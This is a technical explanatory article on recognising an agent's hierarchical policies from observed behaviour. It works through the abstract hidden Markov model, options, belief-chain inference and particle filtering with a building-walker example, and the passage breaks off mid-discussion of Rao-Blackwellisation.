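# Recognising an agent's hierarchical policies from its actions without assuming a reward function or optimal behaviour

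## What it means to recognise an agent's policies

Policy recognition is the task of inferring the rules an agent follows from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the observer is the person or system that makes the inference. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on this task and the older, related tasks of plan recognition and goal recognition since the late 1970s. Applications include video surveillance, traffic monitoring and software that assists its user.

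For a simple case, consider a person walking through a building. Bui, Venkatesh and West (2002), in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, simulated a building of eight rooms in two wings, with four outside exits and one door in the middle that joins the wings. As the person crosses a room, the observer wants to know which door of the room they are heading for, how they mean to leave the wing, and which exit they will finally use. These questions are related, since people cross a room to leave the wing and leave the wing to reach an exit, but the observer may answer them at different times. Once the person has gone through the middle door, the observer knows how they left the wing. The two exits on the far side are now more likely, but the person may have to cross several more rooms before the observer can tell which of them they want.

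### Goals, plans and policies

In 1978, Schmidt and colleagues defined the original task as taking a sequence of actions, inferring the goal behind it, and organising the actions into a plan. Later work split this task into parts, but the original definition still appears in *Models of Intervention* (2022).

Goal recognition identifies only the agent's objective. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) adopts a formal version in which the observer starts with a description of the world and the actions possible in it, a set of candidate goals of which exactly one is correct, and a sequence of observations. In the building example, the candidates are the four exits, and the answer is one exit or a probability for each. According to *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025), a goal can also be a logical formula, a set of labels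 or a reward function, so recognising goals is not sharply distinct from inferring rewards.

Plan recognition also infers how the agent intends to reach its goal. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, describe its output as a structure containing the actions already seen, the actions still to come and the relations among them. For the walker, that would be an exit and a route to it. They add that goal recognition may be more suitable when speed matters and the detailed plan does not. Activity recognition works at a lower level than both, labelling raw sensor data with terms such as "walking". Whether something counts as an action or a goal depends on the level of the hierarchy being considered. In their example, going to the bakery is an action for somebody who wants bread, but a goal for somebody who is still leaving the house.

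A policy gives the probability of each action in each state the agent may be in. A plan, in the simplest sense, is a list of steps, which a walker can no longer follow if a door on the route is blocked. A policy for reaching the same exit also covers the cells beside the blocked door, so the walker can keep following it. Policy recognition means inferring which policy the agent is currently following at each level of the hierarchy, given what the observer has seen so far. The result is a set of probabilities that changes as the walker moves. At one moment, the observer might assign a probability of 0.8 to "heading for the east door of this room", 0.7 to "leaving the wing by the middle door" and 0.5 to "leaving the building by the south exit".

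The walker in this example is simply going about their business, without trying to help the observer. Researchers call this case keyhole recognition, and it is the one that matters here. In intended recognition, Kautz (1991) writes in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, the observer can assume that the agent is arranging its actions to make its intentions clear. An agent may also try to deceive the observer.

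### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (in the building, the cells of a grid laid over the floor) and a set of actions (a step in one of four directions). For each action $a$, the transition probability $\sigma_a(s,s')$ is the chance that taking $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and not on how the agent got there.

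A policy $\pi$ adds the agent's side, a probability $\sigma_\pi(s,a)$ of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The two together fix how the agent moves:

$$\Pr(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \sigma_\pi(s,a)\,\sigma_a(s,s')$$

Suppose a walker's policy for reaching the north door is to step north with probability 0.8 and east with probability 0.2. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. After one attempted step, the walker is one cell further north with probability 0.72, one cell further east with probability 0.18, and in the same cell with probability 0.10. These probabilities follow from the policy and the success rate, without any assumption about what the walker wants.

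Wants enter through a reward function $R(s,a)$, a number for each state or action that tells how good it is for the agent. Most research on Markov decision processes starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. The long-run value of an action, $Q^*(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus the value of acting as well as possible afterwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

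$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sigma_a(s,s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest $Q^*$. People rarely manage this, and an observer who assumed it would have to declare the first wrong turn impossible. The common remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent picks better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

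$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strictly the agent follows value. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its policy approaches the optimal one. If one corridor is worth one unit more than another, an agent with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one about 2.7 times as often, and an agent with $\beta = 3$ about 20 times as often. The formula allows for mistakes, but for any positive $\beta$ it makes a better action more likely than a worse one. It therefore cannot describe somebody who takes the longer corridor every morning out of habit, unless the observer assumes that the longer corridor is worth more to them.

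Assuming that an agent plans approximately rationally, given its goals and beliefs, lets an observer infer what it wants from how it behaves. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) bases its account of how people understand one another on this assumption. Its method, inverse planning, infers which goals or beliefs would make such a planner act as observed. Inverse reinforcement learning uses similar assumptions to recover a whole reward function.

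### Following a state the observer cannot see

The observer seldom knows the state exactly. A camera may place the walker one cell away from the true position. The hidden Markov model is the simplest treatment of this problem: a state that changes from step to step according to fixed probabilities, and an observation $o$ at each step that depends on the current state with probability $\omega(s,o)$. The observer keeps a belief state, which is a probability for everything hidden at the current moment given all the observations so far. When a new observation $o_t$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief state $b_{t-1}$ into the new one:

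$$b_t(s') \;\propto\; \omega(s',o_t) \sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s)\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum on the right predicts where the agent will be. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the observation than to those that do not, and the observer then rescales the weights to add up to one. The observer can discard old observations because the belief state already contains all the information in them that is relevant to the future.

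The same rule applies when the hidden variable is a policy. Suppose the observer of the walker above initially considers two policies equally likely: the one for the north door, and a mirror image of it for the east door that chooses east with probability 0.8 and north with probability 0.2. Suppose also that the camera now makes no errors, and it shows a step north. That step has probability 0.72 under the north-door policy and 0.18 under the east-door policy, so the probability of the north-door policy rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A second step north raises it to about 0.94. The abstract hidden Markov model (AHMM) of Bui and colleagues extends this calculation to several levels of policies at once.

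### From possible plans to continuous updating

An influential early paper by Kautz and Allen (1986) treated plan recognition as logical deduction from a library of known plans, rather than as probabilistic inference. Kautz illustrates the theory with a library of four plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Getting a gun is a step in both hunting and robbing a bank. An observer who assumes that the library is complete and learns that someone has got a gun can conclude that they are either hunting or robbing a bank, but not which.

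Suppose that the same person then goes to a bank. The theory selects the explanation with the fewest separate plans, so it chooses a robbery over a hunting trip plus cashing a cheque. It does this without considering how common bank robbers are compared with hunters who need cash. Kautz acknowledged this problem, and granted that a major strength of the probabilistic approach was that it could treat some plans as more likely than others beforehand. He also restricted the theory to stereotypical behaviour, whose variants a designer can list in advance, because an observer who tries to construct new plans faces infinitely many of them.

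Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, supplied the missing ranking, and published a fuller version in 1993. Their method builds a Bayesian network and finds the plans with the highest probability. The network is a graph with a node for each uncertain fact and a table of how probable that fact is given the facts that directly affect it. In their best-known example, Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. Logically, a trip and a bombing explain these actions equally well, but the network assigns the trip a higher probability because trips are far more common.

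Goldman and Charniak's *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (1990) describes a program for understanding stories that extends its belief network as it reads. The sentence "Jack went to the liquor-store", for example, leads it to add nodes for a plan to buy liquor. It expands only those hypotheses that are not too improbable. The construction is "dynamic" because the network grows with the text, but the network itself is static, in that it covers a particular set of events and has no standard way of moving from one moment to the next. This suits a short story, but Pynadath and Wellman's *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (2000) points out that a camera over a motorway reports the positions of cars repeatedly for minutes or hours, and a network with a node for every report soon becomes too large to use.

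Leaving time out also causes a subtler problem. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, imagine an astronaut who opens an access panel and starts a generator. Both steps belong to a plan for more electrical power and to a plan for more oxygen, but the oxygen plan also requires switching on the oxygen generator. If the astronaut goes on to other things without taking that last step, the power plan should seem more and more likely. Neither the logical theory nor the static network supports this inference, because they can represent that an action has happened or that it never will, but not that it has not happened yet. The criticism carries some weight because Goldman had helped to build the static network.

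Work from the mid-1990s onward modelled both time and circumstances. Pynadath and Wellman (1995), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, built a network for a single driver that covers three successive moments and includes the surrounding traffic. In one case, the observer is driving in the middle lane and the car behind moves into the right-hand lane. Pynadath and Wellman assume that drivers prefer to overtake on the left, so the network assigns a probability of 0.64 to a plain lane change and 0.35 to overtaking. If another car blocks the observer's left side, the probability that the same move is overtaking rises to 0.53, making it the more likely explanation.

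For longer streams, researchers turned to dynamic Bayesian networks, which repeat one small network at every time step and carry a belief state forward from each copy to the next. The hidden Markov model is the simplest example. However, Pynadath and Wellman reported in 2000 that approximate methods of this general kind still took several minutes to answer a question, which was too slow for traffic and air combat, which required answers in seconds.

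### Leaving the reward out

By 2002, Bui and colleagues had named three sources of uncertainty in the task, all of which arise with the walker. Someone who means to leave by the south exit can go through different rooms, so the observer cannot be sure which sub-plan they will choose. A step may fail or go astray, so the result of an action is uncertain even when the choice is known. The camera may also put the person in the wrong cell. Most earlier systems had avoided this last uncertainty by assuming that the observer sees each action directly and accurately.

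The observer still has to decide where the probabilities of the agent's choices should come from. Pynadath and Wellman (1995) distinguish plan recognition from pattern recognition in general by the rational origin of plans. Plans come from an agent with beliefs, preferences and abilities, and an observer who knows these can rule out many possibilities. An observer who applies this idea fully proposes a reward function, works out how a roughly rational agent would pursue it, and compares the result with what the agent did.

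Bui and colleagues borrowed the idea of policies that call on other policies from planning research, which used it to find the best policy for a given reward. They kept the hierarchy but dropped the reward. The observer has a library of policies, each of which states directly how likely the agent is to take each action, and infers which ones the agent is following. They accept that behaviour carries some information about reward, but they chose not to extract it, so that the model would allow "tracking arbitrary agent's behaviours, regardless of whether they are optimal or not".

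When a person usually takes the longer corridor in the morning, an observer who reasons through a reward function has to find something that makes that corridor worth taking, or else treat each such choice as a mistake. An observer with a policy library can record that the person takes it nine times in ten without explaining why. However, the library holds only probabilities that somebody has entered or a learning method has drawn from recorded behaviour, whereas a reward function and a planner would give a probability for every corridor in the building, including those where nobody has yet seen this person walk. Bui and colleagues set the probabilities for their simulated building by hand.

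## How a hierarchy of policies is written down without a reward

The smallest entry in the observer's library is a policy for one part of the world, such as a single room. Bui and colleagues call this a local policy and define it by four components:

$$\pi = \langle S, D, \beta, \sigma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of applicable states, where the policy can start and run. $D$ is the set of destination states, where it can stop. The stopping probability $\beta(d)$ is the chance, always greater than zero, that the policy stops on reaching destination $d$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in Boltzmann rationality.) The selection function $\sigma(s,a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, as in any ordinary policy. Since the policy doesn't specify actions for states outside $S$, it must stop with probability 1 at any destination outside $S$.

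Each room in the simulated building is a five-by-five grid of cells, with a door in the middle of each wall it shares with another room. For the policy "leave this room by the east door", $S$ is the set of 25 cells in the room and $D$ is the set of cells just beyond its doors. All stopping probabilities are 1. The selection function is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each of the four directions.

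Destinations can also lie inside $S$, which allows the time of stopping to vary. A policy for standing at a noticeboard might apply in the cells in front of the board and stop with probability 0.1 after each time step, so that visits last ten steps on average. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that a constant stopping probability can give the same expected duration as a fixed time limit while depending only on the current state. Unlike with a fixed limit, however, the durations vary widely. The most likely duration is one step, and about one visit in eight lasts more than twenty. To set a fixed limit, the designer would have to include a clock in the state.

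### Policies that choose other policies

An abstract policy has the same four components, except that it selects policies instead of actions. If $\Pi$ is a set of lower-level policies, $\sigma_{\pi^*}(s,\pi)$ is the probability that the abstract policy $\pi^*$ selects $\pi \in \Pi$ in state $s$. $\pi^*$ may select only policies that apply in $s$. Its applicable states must be among the applicable states of the policies in $\Pi$, and its destinations must be among their destinations. A single action counts as a policy that always stops after one step, so the same definition works at every level.

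A policy hierarchy is then a sequence of sets

$$\mathcal{H} = (\Pi_0, \Pi_1, \ldots, \Pi_K)$$

in which $\Pi_0$ contains the actions and every policy in $\Pi_k$ selects among the policies in $\Pi_{k-1}$. The building has three levels above the actions:

| Level | Where the policies apply | Number of policies | What each policy selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The whole building | 4, one for each outside exit | A way out of the current wing |
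| 2 | One of the 2 wings | 3 per wing, one for each way out | A door of the current room |
| 1 | One of the 8 rooms | 4 per room, one for each door | A step |
| 0 | One cell | 4, one for each direction | Nothing further |

The designer writes "leave this room by the east door" only once, and every wing-level policy whose route crosses the room can use it. The tables also stay fairly small because a wing-level policy needs probabilities for only the four room-level policies that apply in the walker's current room, not all 32 in the library.

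The method of building a hierarchy out of rooms and wings comes from planning research, where it is called region-based decomposition. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) divides the state space into regions that do not overlap. A region's exit periphery is the set of states outside it that a single action can reach from inside. A policy for the region runs until the agent reaches the exit periphery. Bui and colleagues apply this division repeatedly, first to the building, then to its wings and then to their rooms.

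In this kind of hierarchy, no destination lies inside the region its policy covers, so a policy always stops when the agent crosses the region's boundary. An observer who can see the agent's exact cell therefore knows when each policy starts and stops, which makes the inference much easier. The noticeboard policy would break this rule, because a person can stop reading without crossing a boundary.

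### One execution, step by step

Bui and colleagues give some of the probabilities for their building, enough to follow a walker from the west entrance. Each of the four outside exits has a 0.25 probability of being the final destination. In this example, the walker is heading for the east exit.

At the west entrance, the building-level policy for the east exit selects "leave the wing by the middle door" with probability 0.9 and "leave the wing by the south exit" with probability 0.1. If it selects the middle door, the wing-level policy selects the right-hand door of the room with probability 0.8 and the back door with probability 0.2. If the wing-level policy selects the right-hand door, the room-level policy takes a step to the right with probability 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is divided among the other directions. The effects of the action then determine where the walker ends up.

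After the step, the model checks which policies stop, starting from the bottom. An action always stops. A policy at a higher level can stop only if the policy that it selected has just stopped:

$$\Pr(\pi^k \text{ stops in } s) = \begin{cases} \beta_{\pi^k}(s) & \text{if } \pi^{k-1} \text{ has just stopped} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_{\pi^k}(s)$ counts as zero if $s$ is not a destination of $\pi^k$. If the walker is still in the room, the room-level policy continues, and so do the two above it. The only new choice is the next step. Once the walker goes through the right-hand door, the room-level policy stops and the wing-level policy selects another one for the next room. At the middle door, the room-level and wing-level policies both stop. The building-level policy then selects a way out of the second wing, and the new wing-level policy selects a door. Each new selection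 follows the same rule:

$$\Pr(\text{next policy at level } k \text{ is } \pi) = \sigma_{\pi^{k+1}}(s, \pi)$$

For a walker bound for the east exit, the probability of the first choices described above is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. Multiplying this by 0.25, the probability that the walker is bound for the east exit, gives 0.09. Each factor is the probability of a choice. The formulas for stopping and selection use only such probabilities, with no measure of how much the walker wants to reach the east exit or avoid a detour. The observer also does not have to look ahead, because a selection probability is an entry in a table, whereas the optimal values $Q^*$ of the first section depend on everything that might happen after an action.

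The table gives the south exit a probability of 0.1, although that exit is in the same wing as the west entrance and leads out of the building. A planner whose only goal is to reach the east exit would have no reason to choose the south exit. The library includes this choice, like the habit of taking the longer corridor, without a reason for it.

### What planning needed and recognition could drop

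The structure of these policies comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to collect more reward. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the option, a course of action that lasts for a variable number of steps. An option consists of an initiation set (the states where it can start), a policy, and a termination condition (the probability of stopping in each state). These correspond to $S$, $\sigma$ and $\beta$, and $D$ is the set of states where the probability of stopping is above zero. Options can select other options, so they can also form a hierarchy.

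Sutton and his co-authors wanted agents to plan and learn faster. One of their examples is a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. They provided two options for each room, one leading to each of its hallways. A planner works out the value of each cell through repeated updates, working outward from the goal. When the agent could choose only single steps, correct values spread by one cell per update, and most cells still had their initial value of zero after two updates. With the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value after two updates, because each update covered a whole room.

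To plan in this way, the agent needs two predictions in addition to the three components of each option. A reward model predicts the total reward the agent will collect while the option runs, and a second model predicts where the option will end, discounted by how long that takes. The agent uses these to calculate the value of each option in each state, and selects the best one. Sutton and colleagues also used values to change the options. They trained the policy of a hallway option by giving a value of 1 to the intended hallway and 0 to any other way out of the room. They also let the agent interrupt an option as soon as switching to another had a higher value than continuing.

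Bui and colleagues dropped the reward, and with it the values used to select, train and interrupt options. The model of behaviour is still complete, because reward was never part of an option. Klissarov and colleagues confirm that the definition does not require an option to optimise anything, although many methods for creating options do give each one an objective. A planning agent needs rewards to decide which options to create and select, but an observer needs only the probabilities with which the agent selects them. *On the Recognition of Abstract Markov Policies* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2000) had already taken this step two years before the full model, using policies from planning to model behaviour and describing plan recognition as the inverse of planning.

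The change of purpose also changes what makes a hierarchy good. A planner that commits to sub-policies may miss the best behaviour, because the combinations they allow may not include it. In another example, Sutton and colleagues gave an agent seven options, each leading directly to one landmark. The best route that followed every option to its end took 600 steps. When the agent could interrupt options, it cut corners and took 474 steps. The best possible route using single steps took 425. A planner would want to remove the 175 extra steps in the first route. But if a real agent does walk from landmark to landmark, the observer needs those landmark policies in the library, even if the route is wasteful.

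The policies within rooms differ for the same reason. In the planning example, a hallway option follows a shortest path to its hallway and minimises the risk of accidentally entering the other one. In the sample from the recognition example, a policy whose door is on the right takes only half of its steps to the right. That would be poor planning, but it could accurately describe someone who wanders while crossing a room.

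Without interruption, the building's policies stop only when a person leaves the room, even though the person may change their mind halfway across. The definition lets the designer allow for this by making every cell of the room a destination with a small stopping probability, so that the wing-level policy sometimes selects a new door before the person has reached the old one. The model would then describe how often people change their minds, and where, without comparing values. However, the observer could no longer tell from the room boundaries alone when each policy starts and stops.

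### Why the current cell is not enough

Every policy in the hierarchy chooses based on the current state alone. If there is only one level of policies above the actions, the walker's path is therefore Markovian, meaning that the current cell alone determines the probabilities for the next one. This generally no longer holds when there are two or more levels.

Suppose that someone bound for the middle door crosses the same room on two days. On Monday they enter from the west, and the wing-level policy selects the east door. On Tuesday they enter from the south, and it selects the north door. They pass through the centre cell on both days, but from there they step east on Monday and north on Tuesday. The wing-level and building-level policies are the same on both days. Only the room-level policy differs, and the walker's position does not show which one is running. Similarly, in the planning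 model of Hauskrecht and colleagues, an agent's action inside a region generally depends on where it last entered the region. Sutton and colleagues give the example of picking up an object and putting it down, which may require different actions in the same intermediate state.

An observer who kept only one table of action probabilities for each cell would record an even split between east and north in the centre cell, which would be wrong on both days. Modelling the walker as a Boltzmann-rational agent with a single fixed reward function over cells has the same problem, since the agent's action probabilities in a cell are always the same. A reward-based model could avoid this by including the walker's current sub-goal in the state, but the observer would then also have to infer that hidden sub-goal.

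In the AHMM, the hidden information is the list of policies currently running. If the observer knew this list and the current cell, the earlier path would not help predict the next step. The belief state therefore has to cover the position and the policies at every level, and the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially with the number of levels.

The Markov property also returns if the observer looks only at the states in which lower-level policies end. Forestier and Varaiya showed this in 1978 for a two-level hierarchy. For the walker, these states are the cells just beyond the doors. Each time the walker reaches one, the wing-level policy selects again based on that cell, so the path across the previous room no longer matters. Bui and colleagues extend this idea to any level. An observer interested only in movement between wings can treat "leave the wing by the middle door"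 as a single long action and ignore the steps within it.

### When a policy ends in the wrong place

The destinations of the policy "leave this room by the east door" also include the cells beyond the other doors. If the walker drifts out through the north door, the policy stops there, just as it would have at the east door. Bui and colleagues expect an agent to reach the intended destination more often than the others, but their definition does not require it. The words "by the east door" help a human reader, but the calculation uses only the policy's four components, none of which marks one destination as a success.

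They relate this to a philosophical account of intention by Cohen and Levesque (1990), in which an intention can end without the agent achieving its goal. In the options framework, a policy can also end without reaching its goal. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot's policy for docking with its battery charger stops when the robot has docked or is no longer in a position to see the charger.

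Whether or not the room-level policy ended as intended, the wing-level policy is still running, and it selects a new room-level policy from the probabilities for the walker's current cell. Its table already contains the probability of choosing each door from there, even if the walker has ended up in a room further from the middle door. Replanning is therefore an ordinary selection, whereas a plan that is only a list of steps would need one added procedure for noticing the failure and another for repairing the plan.

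Including the state also helps the observer interpret a change of policy. A person who stops doing one thing and starts another may have failed and be trying another way, or may have succeeded and moved on to a new goal. As Bui and colleagues argue, a model without the state cannot distinguish these cases. In the building, the observer has evidence about which door the walker used and whether they are still trying to leave the wing by the same exit.

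The weakness of this treatment is that the new selection does not depend on the failure. A walker who finds the right-hand door locked, leaves by another door and later returns to the same starting cell will again select the right-hand door with probability 0.8, whereas a real person would probably remember that it was locked. The model can represent this only if the state includes what the walker has learned about the door, or if the policies have some form of memory.

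### What the observer must be given

Even without a reward, someone must specify the levels, the policies at each level, and the selection and stopping probabilities. The observer also needs the initial probabilities of the top-level policies and a model of the camera's errors. Bui and colleagues (2002) assumed that the hierarchy was known and left learning the probabilities from recorded behaviour for later.

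Even a small building can require many probabilities. If every room has its own tables, the 32 room-level policies alone contain 3,200, because each policy gives a probability for each of four directions in each of 25 cells. When a state consists of several largely independent variables, such as a person's position and whether the lights are on, a designer can shorten the tables by listing only the variables that affect each choice.

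The designer specifies the effects of actions separately from the walker's choices. These effects matter directly only at the bottom of the hierarchy, where a step may succeed or fail. If the environment changes, for example because a floor becomes slippery, the designer can change the probability that a step succeeds without changing the walker's choices. An observer interested only in positions can instead combine choices and effects into one table for each room-level policy, which gives the probability of moving from each cell to each neighbouring cell. However, that observer could no longer tell a walker who chose to turn north from one who slipped.

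The choice of policies also limits which behaviours the observer can describe. Sutton and his co-authors met the same limit in their planning example with four rooms. When they moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room, the hallway options could no longer take the agent to the goal and stop there, so they added single steps to the agent's choices. Similarly, a library that contains only policies for leaving rooms cannot describe well someone who comes in and sits down. When Bui and colleagues applied their model to camera images of people in a laboratory, they included a separate policy for walking around the room, alongside those for heading to particular places.

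## How the observer works out which policies are running

For example, a building has two exits, L and R, and a hall with a west door and an east door. A walker is heading for one of the exits, and the observer initially considers both equally likely. The policy for exit L selects the sub-policy "west" (leave the hall by the west door) with probability 0.8 and "east" with probability 0.2. The policy for exit R selects them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. A step goes west with probability 0.9 under "west" and 0.2 under "east". To keep the arithmetic short, these probabilities are the same in every cell, and the observer sees each step exactly.

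The observer needs a probability for each combination of exit and sub-policy. Before the first step, L with "west" has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, L with "east" has 0.10, R with "west" has 0.15 and R with "east" has 0.35. When the walker steps west, the observer multiplies the two "west" probabilities by 0.9 and the two "east" probabilities by 0.2, then rescales all four so they add up to one. The probability of exit L is the sum of the two probabilities for combinations that contain L.

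| What the observer has seen | Probability of "west" | Probability of exit L |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| One step west | 0.846 | 0.650 |
| Two steps west, same sub-policy | 0.961 | 0.708 |
| Three steps west, same sub-policy | 0.991 | 0.723 |
| Two steps west, the sub-policy ends, one more step west | 0.895 | 0.818 |

While the same sub-policy is running, the probability of L can never pass 0.727, however many steps west the walker takes. The steps only show which door the walker is heading for. Once the observer is sure it is the west door, the probability of L depends only on how much more often people bound for L choose that door, which gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15) = 0.727.

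A new selection raises this limit. In the last row, the observer knows that the sub-policy ended after the second step. Both sub-policies were equally likely to end there, so the ending gives no evidence about which one was running. The exit policy then selects a sub-policy again with the same probabilities, and a third step west is evidence about this new choice. That step raises the probability of L to 0.818, compared with 0.723 if the old sub-policy had continued.

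An observer who ignored sub-policies and treated every step as a new choice would soon be far too confident. A walker bound for L steps west with an overall probability of 0.76, and one bound for R with a probability of 0.41. If the observer multiplied these probabilities over ten westward steps, L would get a probability of 0.998, even though the walker may have made only one relevant choice.

### What separates the levels

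This limit is an instance of a general result, which Bui and colleagues call Theorem 1. Let $\pi_t^k$ be the policy running at level $k$ at time $t$, $\tau$ the time when it started, and $b$ the state in which it started. Write $U$ for all the policies running above it, and $V$ for everything below it, including the current state. Then

$$\Pr(U \mid V, \pi_t^k, b, \tau) = \Pr(U \mid \pi_t^k, b, \tau)$$

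If the observer knows which sub-policy is running and where and when it started, the walker's latest steps add nothing to what the observer knows about the exit, because a higher-level policy affects those steps only by selecting the sub-policy. Once selected, the sub-policy follows its own probabilities until it stops.

All three conditions are necessary. Suppose people heading for L usually select "west" at the north end of the hall, and people heading for R usually select it at the south end. An observer who knows that "west" is running, but not where it started, can still learn about the exit from the walker's position, because someone now in the northern part probably started there.

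The starting time can matter in the same way. Suppose that people bound for L read a noticeboard before selecting "west", while people bound for R select it at once, from the same cell. A walker who is already far down the hall probably did not stop to read, which makes R more likely. If the observer knows when "west" started, the distance covered since then gives no further evidence about the exit.

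### The network and its endings

The AHMM is a dynamic Bayesian network. At each time step, it has variables for the state, the observation, the policy at each level, and whether each of those policies has just ended. The links between these variables follow the stopping and selection rules in the previous section.

Many of these links matter only some of the time. For example, while a wing-level policy is still running, the building-level policy has no influence on which wing-level policy runs at the next step. Once the wing-level policy has ended, it has no influence on which one is selected next. Bui and colleagues simplify the network by using this kind of independence, which holds only for particular values of another variable.

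They also replace all the ending variables with one number, $l_t$, the highest level at which a policy ended. The observer needs only this number because a policy can end only if every policy below it has ended. For the walker in the simulated building, $l_t$ is 0 after a step within a room, 1 after a step into another room of the same wing, and 2 after a step through the middle door. It never reaches 3 because, in the model, the policy for leaving the building runs throughout.

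An observer who knew $l_t$ for every past step could merge all the copies of a policy from one run into a single node. The network would then be a tree in which the building-level policy leads to a series of wing-level policies, each of which leads to a series of room-level policies. If the observer also knew the states, the network would have no loops, and exact inference would take time proportional to the network's size.

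### The belief state as a chain

An observer who knows all the past states and when each past policy ended also knows where and when every current policy started. Theorem 1 therefore applies at every level at once. The belief state can then be a chain with the current state at the bottom, where each policy is directly linked only to what is immediately above and below it. Bui and colleagues call this the belief chain.

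The chain takes less storage than a table of every combination. Leaving the state aside, the walker in the simulated building can follow any of 4 building-level, 3 wing-level and 4 room-level policies while stepping in any of 4 directions, which makes 192 combinations. The chain needs 4 probabilities for the top level and tables of 12, 12 and 16 for the links, or 44 numbers in all. With ten levels and four possibilities at each, there would be 1,048,576 combinations, but the chain would need only 148 numbers.

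If at most $C$ policies apply at one level in any state, and at most $C$ cells lie within one step, the chain needs on the order of $KC^2$ numbers for $K$ levels. The library for a large building may contain thousands of policies, but only those that apply where the current policy started can be running, so $C$ stays roughly constant as the building grows.

Murphy and Paskin's *Linear Time Inference in Hierarchical HMMs* traces the chain to a restriction in the AHMM, where the choice at each level depends only on the level immediately above and the state. A room-level choice may therefore depend on how the walker means to leave the wing, but not directly on the exit. If people bound for the south exit hurried through every room, the designer would need separate wing-level and room-level policies for them. The paper studies a closely related model, the hierarchical hidden Markov model, in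 which the choice at each level may depend on all the levels above it. Its inference method is exact and takes time proportional to the length of the recording, whereas the original method for hierarchical models took time proportional to the cube of that length. However, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of levels.

To update the chain, the observer first accounts for the new state and $l_t$, working from the bottom up. The new state changes the probabilities of the actions that could have produced it, which in turn change the probabilities of the room-level policies, and so on. A policy also provides evidence when it ends, or when it continues but could have ended. If "west" in the opening example had been five times as likely as "east" to end after the second step, the ending alone would have raised the probability of L from 0.708 to 0.723.

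The observer then prepares the chain for the next step by keeping the part above level $l_t$, because those policies are still running. It replaces the part at and below $l_t$ with a new one built from the selection probabilities for the current state. For example, when the walker enters another room of the same wing, the observer replaces only the room-level policy and the action.

The work at each step is therefore proportional to $l_t$, which is usually small. If room-level policies end on one step in ten, and policies at each higher level end a tenth as often as those one level below, the average $l_t$ is about 0.11, no matter how many levels there are. Bui and colleagues assume that endings become exponentially rarer at higher levels, and conclude that the average work per update does not depend on $K$. The assumption is reasonable for rooms, wings and buildings. If higher-level policies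 ended almost as often as lower-level ones, the work would grow with the number of levels.

### When states and endings are uncertain

Real cameras are imperfect, so the observer may not know whether the walker has gone through a door, and therefore whether a policy has ended. Even with perfect cameras, the observer could miss the end of a policy such as reading a noticeboard, because a person can stop reading without moving.

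Suppose that in the opening example the observer sees all three westward steps but thinks there is an even chance that the sub-policy ended after the second. If it continued, the third step had probability 0.873. If it ended and the walker made a new choice, the third step had probability 0.658. After seeing the step, the observer gives the two histories weights of 0.57 and 0.43. The probability of L is 0.723 under the first and 0.818 under the second, so the weighted average is 0.764.

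Each history has its own chain, but the average of these chains is generally not a chain, because the observer no longer knows when the current sub-policy started. The observer could keep a separate chain for every possible history, but the number of histories doubles with each uncertain ending. Twenty uncertain endings give more than a million histories, even if the observer knows the walker's position exactly.

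The standard remedy is a particle filter, which represents the belief state by a limited number of random samples. In a plain particle filter, each sample is one complete guess about everything hidden, such as "in this cell, heading for the east door, leaving by the middle door, bound for the south exit". At each time step, the observer extends every sample and gives more weight to those that fit the new observation. The probability of the south exit is the total weight of the samples that contain it. From time to time the observer resamples, copying high-weight samples and dropping low-weight ones, so that computation goes to plausible guesses.

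A full guess for an AHMM includes a policy at every level, but the policies' probabilities could be calculated exactly if the states and endings were known. Rao-Blackwellisation, a method named after a theorem in statistics, uses this fact by sampling some of the variables and calculating the probabilities of the rest exactly for each sample. In *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2013; first presented in 2000) showed how to use it for dynamic Bayesian networks in general and tested it on problems that included a robot building a map while finding its own position on it.

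The theorem concerns variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its mean. If $r$ stands for the sampled variables and $f$ for the quantity of interest, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[f \mid r]\big) + \operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid r)\big]$$

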